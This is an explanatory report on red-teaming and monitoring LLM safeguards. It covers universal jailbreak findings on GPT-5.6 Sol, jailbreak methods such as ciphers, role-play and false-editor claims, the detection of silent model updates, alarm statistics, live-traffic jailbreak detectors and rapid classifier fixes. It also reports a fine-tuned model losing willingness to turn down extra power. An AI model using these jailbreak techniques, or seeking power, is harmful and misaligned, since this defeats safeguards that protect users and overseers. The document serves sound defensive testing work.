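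Choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them can also make a new model look more improved than it is. OpenAI built its current benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, because scores on its earlier tests had become too high to show much progress. Hard prompts are useful for finding the weaknesses that remain, but some of the original failures will have happened by chance. Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. One run will produce about 100 failures, and if the developer sends those 100 prompts to the same model again, it will fail on only about 10. If a new model were no better, someone who compared its 10 failures with the old model's original 100 could mistake the drop for a 90% improvement. The developer can avoid this mistake by running both models on a new set of prompts.

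### Conflicting results on GPT-5.6 Sol

Two groups of skilled testers examined GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, but according to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found them in every round of its testing.

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The ordinary programming interface | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live classifier results |
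| Method | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance, some with a fixed follow-up | Several rounds, with OpenAI improving the safeguards in response |
| Date | The week of July 13 | Before OpenAI published its account on July 9 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None in five domains | Some in cybersecurity in every round, often within hours |

The institute's access explains much of the difference. A tester who can see which safeguard stopped a prompt, and why, can change the part that caused the problem and try again. OpenAI says real attackers wouldn't have this information. An attacker with an ordinary account would have to guess, and would probably need more hours than the institute did. But attackers can spend months on the problem and share what they learn, so they could still succeed.

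The safeguards had probably changed between the tests as well. OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-protected system. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Both results can be correct, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a large set of common attacks but experts with extra information could get past its safeguards. A company that saw only FAR.AI's result could easily conclude that the model had no universal jailbreaks.

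The same thing had happened with the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, while FAR.AI found none in any domain.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, although the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. If every system can eventually be broken, the time it takes is more informative than whether the system passes a particular test. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol gives only a lower bound on that time, because the search ended before anyone had found a jailbreak.

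### Whether rare successes matter

An undetected jailbreak may do little damage if the answers aren't very useful. For example, much weaker models could also have written the exploit that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers. OpenAI argues more broadly that a single harmful answer is less worrying than a universal jailbreak, because it expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. It argues that if every turn needs a separate jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker's costs grow exponentially.

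An attacker's chance of completing a long attack depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 turns and each attempt to get past the safeguards works 90% of the time. If one failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But if the attacker can try again, the 50 turns will take about 56 attempts on average, only about six more than if none failed. Rare successes are therefore less worrying if failed attempts have consequences, such as a suspended account. OpenAI restricts or bans accounts that show a pattern of misuse, but its monitors first have to detect the pattern. An attacker with a universal jailbreak also doesn't need to find a new attack for each turn.

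Defenders might also hope for a jailbreak tax, the capability a model may lose when it has to decode a cipher or stay in character while doing a task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applying 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

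When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. A more capable model therefore gives an attacker more useful answers and loses less of its ability to the jailbreak.

The kinds of jailbreak that a person could most easily write reduced model performance the least. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which Haiku couldn't decode at all. The other nine used techniques such as role-play and false instructions, and the performance loss they caused fell to single digits for every model more capable than Haiku. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more than short ones, so a short persuasive message in plain English probably reduces a current model's performance very little.

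Performance may still drop on harder tasks. Across all the models, it fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%, using a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual harmlessness training. A loss that large would be a real obstacle to a long cyberattack.

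But an attacker can use a better jailbreak than the average one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the jailbreak and the early safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after further fixes it completed none. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities, so the protection came entirely from the safeguards.

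## Repeated testing of a changing system

OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stopped the best jailbreak the company had found, but that result applies to the system as it was when tested. Later changes to the model, its monitors or its instructions could weaken the safeguards, so someone has to keep testing them.

Repeated testing is one of the two parts of continuous monitoring. The tester lists every way a prompt can reach the system, watches for changes, reruns a fixed set of attack prompts, and runs a new set. The tester then compares the results in each category with earlier ones and investigates anything that has got worse.

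### Listing the attack surface

The attack surface is every model version, setting, input channel and connected tool through which a prompt can reach the system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed system into three layers. The first is changes to the model itself, such as new training and compression. The second is changes to the system around it, such as new system prompts, classifiers, tools, routing rules and limits on reasoning. The third covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and switches to another model mid-conversation.

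The publisher's list might look like this.

| Part of the system | What to list | A change that calls for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and any model that takes over flagged requests | A new or compressed version |
| Settings | Reasoning on or off, randomness, length of answers | Turning reasoning off to save money |
| Instructions | The system prompt, including who counts as an editor | Any rewrite |
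| Safeguards | Classifiers and the scores at which they block | A higher limit to reduce false alarms |
| Input channels | Languages, typed messages, files, images, earlier turns | Letting readers upload photos |
| Tools and documents | Web search, the book database | Adding the new novel's manuscript |
| Access points | Website, phone app, programming interface | A phone app with its own system prompt |

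The list should also name the company that hosts each model, because the same model can behave differently on another host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface lacks. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku until September 10, 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

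Two models, reasoning on or off, two access points and four languages make 32 configurations. The publisher could test the most heavily used ones often and include every model, reasoning setting, access point and language in at least one regular test.

### What each tester can see

A developer knows when it has changed the weights, a classifier or a routing rule, and it can run the old and new versions side by side. But it may not know what its business customers have put in their system prompts or which tools they have connected. Those customers can see their own instructions, documents and conversation logs, but they depend on the developer to tell them about changes to the model. Outside testers usually have only the model's answers and whatever the companies publish.

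Companies publish little about which version of a model a customer is using. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a name that fixes the version a customer gets. Many customers instead use an alias, a general name that the company can reassign to a newer model. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two companies publish a list of the versions their aliases currently refer to, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot disclose exactly which version it uses.

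Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one in the safety report. Anthropic comes closest by stating in its Claude Opus 4.7 report that the tests used the final released version, but outsiders still have to take the company's word that it serves that version with the same safeguards. The disclosure scores come from one rater, whose evidence a co-author audited, and they don't measure how carefully companies manage changes internally.

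Contracts can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting outside benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, which might or might not cover an independent safety test.

Business customers have some control over when they adopt a new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises them to stay on a fixed version where they can, rerun their tests after even a minor update, and keep a few "canary" prompts whose answers would reveal a change in the model's usual behavior. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests, and checking for weakened refusals, whenever the model, prompt templates, document search or documents change substantially.

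Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that the customer write down what the model must do, set a pass mark for each category of risk, and not adopt an update that falls below any of them until someone has reviewed it. They tried this by hand with 25 coding prompts on several Claude models. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the service, but they also saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another, so chance could explain the failure just as well.

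### Detecting a change from the outside

An outside tester can detect some changes to a model without sending any harmful prompts. Some programming interfaces return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its most likely next tokens. Nearly any change to the model's weights shifts these values slightly, even when the answer stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used this to build a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, then repeat the request to get several readings, because the values vary slightly even on an unchanged model. For each token i, they average its log probability over an earlier group of readings, a_i, and over a later group, b_i. With n tokens, the test statistic is

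S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n

For example, suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 yesterday, and −0.5, −1.4 and −4.3 today. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, so their average, S, is 0.4. To test whether chance could explain this, the tester pools the readings from both days, randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates S, then repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.4, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

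The researchers ran the test every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 of the 10 providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

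The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed. One probably reflects only a superficial change in how the provider converts text to tokens, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

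In controlled tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities.

#### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always choose the most probable token. If one token is far ahead, a small change to the model will rarely alter that choice. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, the service may return either one, and even a tiny change can put one of them permanently ahead. The researchers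 call prompts that produce such ties border inputs.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples up to five of these inputs 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples each input only three times.

Suppose the reference answers to each of five border inputs are half "A" and half "B". If nothing has changed, three new answers to one input will all match a quarter of the time (2 × (1/2)^3), so one input is a poor test. All five inputs will give three matching answers only about one time in a thousand ((1/4)^5). If a change has broken all five ties, all five inputs will give three matching answers every time.

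Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for the next best text-only method at similar accuracy. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 78%. They had to exclude two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. They chose inexpensive endpoints, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. Border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to work on another, so each model needs its own search.

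#### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize a stream of requests containing only "x" and send them to the old model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by using ordinary prompts. The tester needs to run a trusted copy of the model locally, so their method works for open-weight models.

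For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and many from the local copy, then scores every answer by how well the local copy predicts its words. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. If its answers tend to rank near the top or bottom, the models differ. In the researchers' experiments, the test detected compressed models, fine-tuned models and models with a hidden system prompt that encouraged jailbreaks. It detected them more reliably than two other statistical tests that used the same number of requests.

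All these methods can miss changes that matter for safety. If a developer raises the score at which a classifier blocks an answer, the response to "x" will probably stay the same, because "x" was never close to being blocked. An unchanged result therefore doesn't justify skipping the attack tests.

### Deciding whether a change matters

To learn whether a detected change made the model less safe, the tester has to compare how the old and new versions respond to attacks. The provider may only have moved the model to different hardware, or may have made it refuse more reliably.

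Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for this. They sort a system's responses into outcomes such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If g_t(x) is the outcome for request x in version t, the drift between that version and the next is

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

D is the share of requests whose outcome changes. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful prompts before and after an update. The updated model refuses six prompts it used to answer and answers four it used to refuse, so D is 10/200, or 5%. The model answers two fewer prompts overall, so a summary score would show an improvement, but an attacker has gained four working prompts. Abbas and colleagues treat D as a way to find the requests that need inspection, since a changed outcome may be an improvement.

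D also misses some changes. If the old version answered a question vaguely and the new one answers it in dangerous detail, both outcomes count as "answer". Random variation causes the opposite error, a difference in outcomes when the model hasn't changed. If a model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester therefore needs to know how often an unchanged model's outcomes differ between runs.

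#### Measuring the noise first

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first measured noise by asking each version of a model the same questions twice. Nothing had changed between the two runs, so any difference between them was noise. He then compared different versions and calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time.

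The smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change Kaplan could detect in how often a model gave the desired answer was about 3 to 11 percentage points. With 35 harmful requests in one wording each, it was about 11 to 23 points. Reducing it from 20 points to 5 would take 16 times as many requests, or 560.

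A better judge would have helped much less, because the judge model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in the main comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers.

Kaplan tested the method on two small open models, which he fine-tuned on medical advice containing different shares of subtly harmful answers. In a preliminary run, the average across seven kinds of behavior fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. That average hid a drop of about 18 points in one of the seven, the model's willingness to turn down extra power or resources for itself.

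The results also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B's score on that behavior fell by about one point with reasoning on and by 30 with reasoning off. Refusals may follow the same pattern. After training on correct medical advice alone, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original model's with reasoning off and 9 points lower with reasoning on, though the 9-point drop was too small to distinguish from noise. The refusal comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence. Still, a company that lets customers turn reasoning off should test both settings.

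Kaplan's study included no commercial models and no updates made by a provider. It also found differences of up to about three points when the same model ran on different servers, so even a well-measured small change may not come from training.

### Fixed prompts and fresh ones

A fixed test set makes scores easy to compare, because a change in the score can't come from a change in the questions. If the publisher keeps the Welsh message in its set, it will notice when an update makes that message work again. But a fixed set can miss a new weakness, and it becomes less informative once a developer starts fixing the failures it reveals. Abbas and colleagues recommend running a fresh set alongside the fixed one after every update.

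As with published prompts, comparing results on the fixed and fresh prompts can reveal training to the test, which improves a model's score without making it much safer. If harmful answers fall from 10% to 2% on the fixed prompts but only to 9% on fresh ones, the developer has mostly taught the model to handle the wording of the old prompts. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team that repairs each failure it finds will do best on the prompts it keeps running.

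The problem would be worse if regulators required developers to pass a particular test. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rules that would require a company to retest its model or update its documentation when the model's behavior on a standard set of prompts changes enough. They warn that companies might then optimize for those prompts while behavior on other prompts got worse. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders keep some private, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

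Private test prompts don't stay entirely private, because the tester has to send them to the developer's system. A developer that reviews traffic for new jailbreaks may find a successful test prompt and block it. This is good for users, but the prompt is no longer a fair sample of what attackers could try.

Replacing prompts also breaks the comparison with earlier results, unless the tester runs the new prompts on the old version of the system. Maple and colleagues warned against comparing the two MLCommons releases partly because the prompts had changed. A tester can keep the results comparable by replacing a fifth of the set at a time while the old version is still available.

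### An alarm for 100 prompts

Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 100 independent persuasive prompts and raises an alarm if at least three get harmful answers. Suppose also that an update raises the attack success rate from 0.42% to 7.63%, the rates that *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports for persuasion attacks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

If each prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 100. The chance of an alarm is 1 minus the combined chance of zero, one or two successes.

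| Success rate | No successes | One | Two | Three or more (alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42% | 65.6% | 27.7% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 7.63% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 98.5% |

One hundred prompts are enough to detect a rise this large, since the alarm would go off about 98% of the time when the rise occurs and falsely in about 1% of runs.

Now suppose that the update affects only psychological manipulation, where the success rate on Fable 5.1 was 45.6%, and that only two of the 100 prompts cover it. Even if both succeed, two successes are too few to trigger the alarm. It would go off in only about 10% of runs, when unrelated prompts also succeeded, so the chatbot would usually pass the test despite this weakness.

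The company could instead write ten prompts for each of the study's 55 subcategories and raise an alarm when two in the same subcategory succeed. This would catch the rise in psychological manipulation about 98% of the time. If every subcategory normally had a success rate of 0.42%, about 4% of runs would produce a false alarm in at least one subcategory. Each run would need 550 prompts instead of 100. The company would still need the overall count, because ten prompts would catch a rise to 7.63% in a single subcategory only about 17% of the time.

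Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem with pooled scores when monitoring the quality of a model's answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect a mild decline confined to one topic, but one that combined all topics did not detect it at any of the three sampling rates tried.

#### Prompts that fail together

The 98% and 1% figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Rewordings of one request aren't independent, because a model that answers one version will often answer the others. In the extreme case, 99 prompts might be 33 requests in three wordings each, with all three wordings always succeeding or failing together. One successful request would then set off the alarm. At the old success rate of 0.42%, false alarms would rise from 1% of runs to 13%.

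Errors by the judge can be even more damaging. FAR.AI's judges had a 2.3% error rate on harmless answers. At that rate, 100 harmless answers would set off the alarm about 40% of the time. The company should therefore count an attack as successful only after a person or a stricter panel of judges has confirmed it.

### Testing every day

Frequent tests are more likely to catch a weakness that is open only briefly, but they also produce more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.9% per run, a daily test would produce about three a year, and the chance of a year without one would be about 4%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may take the next real alarm less seriously.

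A monitor raises an alarm when a statistic passes a limit. As *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer wait before the monitor detects a real change.

Rerunning the test after an alarm is often better than raising the limit. If the company acts only when two runs in a row reach three successes, a daily test would produce a false alarm about once in 35 years, while still catching the rise to 7.63% about 97% of the time. This calculation assumes that chance alone causes the false alarms. If three old prompts always work, they will set off the alarm every day, so the company should track known failures separately.

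Some monitors check after every new answer instead of once a day, which makes false alarms much more likely. Li tested a common method that compares recent scores with a baseline after each observation, using the usual 5% significance level each time. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed, because the 5% limit applies to a single test and the monitor ran a new one at every step.

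Li's alternative measures the evidence by how much money a gambler would have. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each result, bets that the system has got worse. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so an alarm set to go off at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however often someone checks.

Suppose the system normally refuses 99% of the test attacks. The bet could multiply the gambler's money by 0.95 after each refusal and by 5.95 after each harmful answer. At the normal rate, these multipliers average exactly 1 (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 5.95 = 1). Starting from $1, two harmful answers in a row would bring the total to about $35 and set off the alarm. Over a long period at the normal rate, a fixed stake would lose almost all the money, so the method adjusts the stake to recent results.

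### When the judge changes

An alarm can also mean that the judge has changed rather than the chatbot. Many companies use another developer's model as the judge, and that developer may update it without notice. A stricter judge would make an unchanged chatbot look less safe, and a more lenient one would hide a real regression.

Li's solution is to have the judge regularly rescore a set of anchors, which are old answers that people have labeled. A change in the chatbot can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels widens or narrows, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

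These experiments measured ordinary answer quality. For jailbreak tests, the anchors should include the answers that are hardest to judge, such as those that begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content. A judge could get worse at scoring these while still scoring obvious cases correctly.

### Cost

Detecting a change costs much less than finding out what it means. If the company with 550 prompts sends each one ten times to allow for random variation, one run produces 5,500 answers. The run costs about $36 before any judging, assuming 200 tokens per prompt, 500 per answer, and prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Daily runs would cost about $13,000 a year. For all 32 of the publisher's configurations, they would cost about $420,000 a year, which is hard to justify for keeping a novel's ending secret.

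Even a small cost can be too much for volunteers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, who developed log-probability tracking, a public project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A sensible compromise is to check for changes every hour, run a small attack test every day, and run the full set after known updates and alarms. The company should also run the full set on a regular schedule, since the hourly checks would miss a change to a classifier. It can save money on judging too. Li's monitor used an inexpensive judge to score every answer and a better one to score only a sample. The cheapest version cost 21% as much as using the better judge on every answer, but it was less sensitive to changes in the judge.

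### Investigating an alarm

Once a second run has ruled out chance and the anchors have ruled out a changed judge, the tester can look for the cause by changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose Welsh prompts triggered the publisher's alarm. The publisher can rerun them with last month's system prompt and the current model, then with the current system prompt and last month's model. If the refusals return only with the old model, the new version is probably responsible, and the publisher can send the developer the prompts, the dates and both sets of results.

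Some faults are harder to reproduce because they affect only some requests. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 fault at Anthropic that sent up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong place. That fault made answers worse, but a similar one could send requests past a safeguard. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, a tester who tried a prompt once would probably miss the fault, but one who tried it 20 times would have a 97% chance of encountering it at least once. Testers should therefore record the time, settings and full answer for every try, including refusals.

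An outside tester can rarely isolate the cause this way, because the developer controls most of the parts and may already have withdrawn the old version. The tester can still show that the same prompt got refusals on one date and harmful answers on another. The developer can then check what it changed between those dates.

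## Monitoring live use and fixing what is found

Scheduled tests contain only the attacks that testers have collected or thought of. Users of a popular chatbot try many more, so a developer should also look for attacks in real conversations and take reports from outsiders. It then has to decide which findings are urgent, fix them, and rerun its tests to check each fix.

### A detector that retrains itself

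Developers can't read millions of conversations, so they use detectors to flag likely attacks. But attackers keep changing their prompts, and a detector trained on old jailbreaks may miss new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023.

The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mainly from prompts that Shen and colleagues had gathered online. To simulate the other 3,000, the researchers took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, and drew ten for each day of the period. About half of the draws favored the prompts with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first. The rest favored the prompts that were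 gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. The prompts were general-purpose wrappers, and the researchers added a different harmful request to each copy.

One jailbreak detector was a small language model trained on the first month of data, with labels that people had checked. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

They then tried self-labeling. Each week, the current detector labeled the new requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers trained its replacement on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. With the detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, self-labeling cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels for every request did no better.

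Self-labeling works when jailbreaks change slowly. If this week's version of a prompt shares most of its wording with last week's, the detector will probably recognize it, and after retraining it can recognize the next version too. The detector also has to be good at the start. When the researchers began with one week of checked labels and allowed 0.3% false alarms, the detector missed 4.5% of jailbreaks without retraining. Self-labeling reduced this to 2.7% when done weekly, but only to 4.4% when done monthly.

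These results probably make self-labeling look better than it would be in practice. Each of the 76 simulated jailbreaks appeared about 40 times on average, so the detector kept receiving texts it had already processed. Jailbreaks also made up a sixth of all requests, so at a 0.1% false alarm rate, more than 99% of the jailbreak labels would be correct. In live traffic, where attacks may be thousands of times rarer, most of those labels would be false alarms, and the next detector would be trained on them.

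### Finding attacks that look new

Self-labeling can make matters worse when a completely new kind of attack appears. Suppose attackers send 1,000 such messages and the detector flags 100 of them. It labels the other 900 as harmless, and its replacement then trains on 900 examples that teach it to let the attack through.

Piet and colleagues therefore developed a second method, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded.

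1. A moderation tool checks the model's answers, and only exchanges with a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak from its payload, the harmful request inside it, and replaces the payload with a blank.
3. The system fills the blank with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

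Counting kinds of harm avoids the common mistake of overrating a prompt that produces the same harm every time. A model given a long story with a new request inserted may ignore the new request and answer the original one. All ten answers would then be harmful in the same way, so the prompt would score only one.

The researchers also tested both methods on two automated attacks that were absent from the training data. Of the attempts that produced a harmful answer, the self-labeling detector caught 10% for one attack and 14% for the other, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. Active monitoring was the weaker method on the main data, where it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, with 1% false alarms. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to show analysts possible new attacks, which they can add to the detector's training data.

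Active monitoring works only for jailbreaks that work with many different requests. The reader's claim to be the book's editor helps with a question about the plot, but not with one about malware. Once the system swapped the payload, the model would refuse, and the monitor would detect no jailbreak. The same problem arises with Amazon's request to fix some code, which has no separate payload to remove. Many of the persuasive prompts that still work on current models are tailored to a particular request, so active monitoring could miss them.

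Other systems look for conversations that differ from the training data. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe one that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses with its safety classifier. The system represents each conversation as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then finds the ten most similar conversations in the training data. If s_i is the similarity to the i-th of these, the novelty score is

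N = ((1 − s_1) + … + (1 − s_10)) / 10

A conversation with an average similarity of 0.6 would score 0.4. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. The minimum spares reviewers from checking isolated oddities, but they may never see an attack that only a few people use.

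Searching only for strange wording is less reliable. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains its classifier when a prompt looks unlike ordinary traffic, and it learned to block some well-known jailbreak templates after only two updates. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation, the requests looked too ordinary to trigger retraining.

### Fast fixes and lasting ones

After confirming a weakness, a developer can rewrite the system prompt, update a classifier, retrain the model or withdraw it. These fixes differ in how soon they take effect and whom they protect.

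| Fix | Time needed | Where it applies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours to days | Products that use that prompt | A persuasive user may still get past it |
| Classifier update | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor; under three weeks for Fable 5 | Traffic that passes through the classifier | It may block more harmless requests |
| Retraining the model | Often months | Users of the new version | It may weaken other refusals |
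| Withdrawal | Hours | Everyone who uses the developer's service | Legitimate users lose the model too |

Using a fast fix first and a lasting one later often makes sense. If the publisher learns that its chatbot names the murderer in Welsh, it can add an instruction about other languages that afternoon. It can then put a small classifier in front of the chatbot to catch answers that reveal the ending. Restoring the Welsh training examples takes longer but reduces the chatbot's dependence on the other two safeguards.

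A classifier is usually the best place for an urgent fix because a developer can retrain it without changing the main model or its refusals. The retrained classifier can still have regressions of its own.

### Updating a classifier from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer who has seen only one or two examples of a new jailbreak can block others of the same kind. They used six jailbreak methods, including ciphers, scenarios resembling role-play, and conversations that gradually become more harmful. For each method, they took a successful example and had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks for other harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on these attacks and on harmless requests.

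With one real example of each method, the classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same type. For altered versions, such as Morse code when the examples had used other ciphers, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Across both groups, the average success rate was about 12% without the generated attacks and 1.3% with them.

The researchers also had a model write text patterns for a filter to match. These patterns cut the success rate of the same type of attack more than 15-fold but were much less effective against altered versions of it.

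The trained classifier refused few additional harmless requests, perhaps partly because its harmless training examples and the test requests came from the same collection, WildChat. The models are also old, and the strongest is GPT-4o. The study gives better evidence that a classifier can learn from very few examples than that it would block nearly every new version of an attack today.

#### Updates at Sangfor

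Sangfor now uses a similar method on live traffic. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes them about two hours. AI agents then generate around 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

About half of the generated examples are harmless, so the classifier doesn't learn to block an entire topic or style. In one test, the original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% and flagged only 1.7%. For gambling-related requests, the original classifier caught only 42.6% of the harmful ones. The update raised this to 98.9% and reduced false alarms from 17.8% to 1.5%.

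Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The fix failed because the models that wrote the training examples, like the model under attack, were weak in such languages.

The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time it takes to notice a threat and collect 30 examples, so the system is exposed for longer than that. Sangfor has also kept the human check at the start to protect the system from poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples. For instance, an attacker could send many harmless messages that look like a new attack, so that the next classifier blocks ordinary customers.

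Sangfor deploys an update only if it does well on the new threat and loses no more than five F1 points on any earlier one. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the classifier misses threats or raises false alarms. Even with this rule, the score on one general safety benchmark fell from 77.8 to 73.8 after the gambling update. Small losses could add up over frequent updates, so a company should also compare its latest version with much older ones.

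Developers can look for new attacks before those attacks reach their own users. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at an interval its user chooses, such as weekly or monthly. It extracts example prompts and summarizes each method for its safety system to consult. This should help with published attacks, but not with those that people share privately.

### The cost of checking every conversation

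Classifiers take computing power and block some harmless requests. Anthropic's first system of this kind added about 23% to the computing power needed to run the model, and it refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

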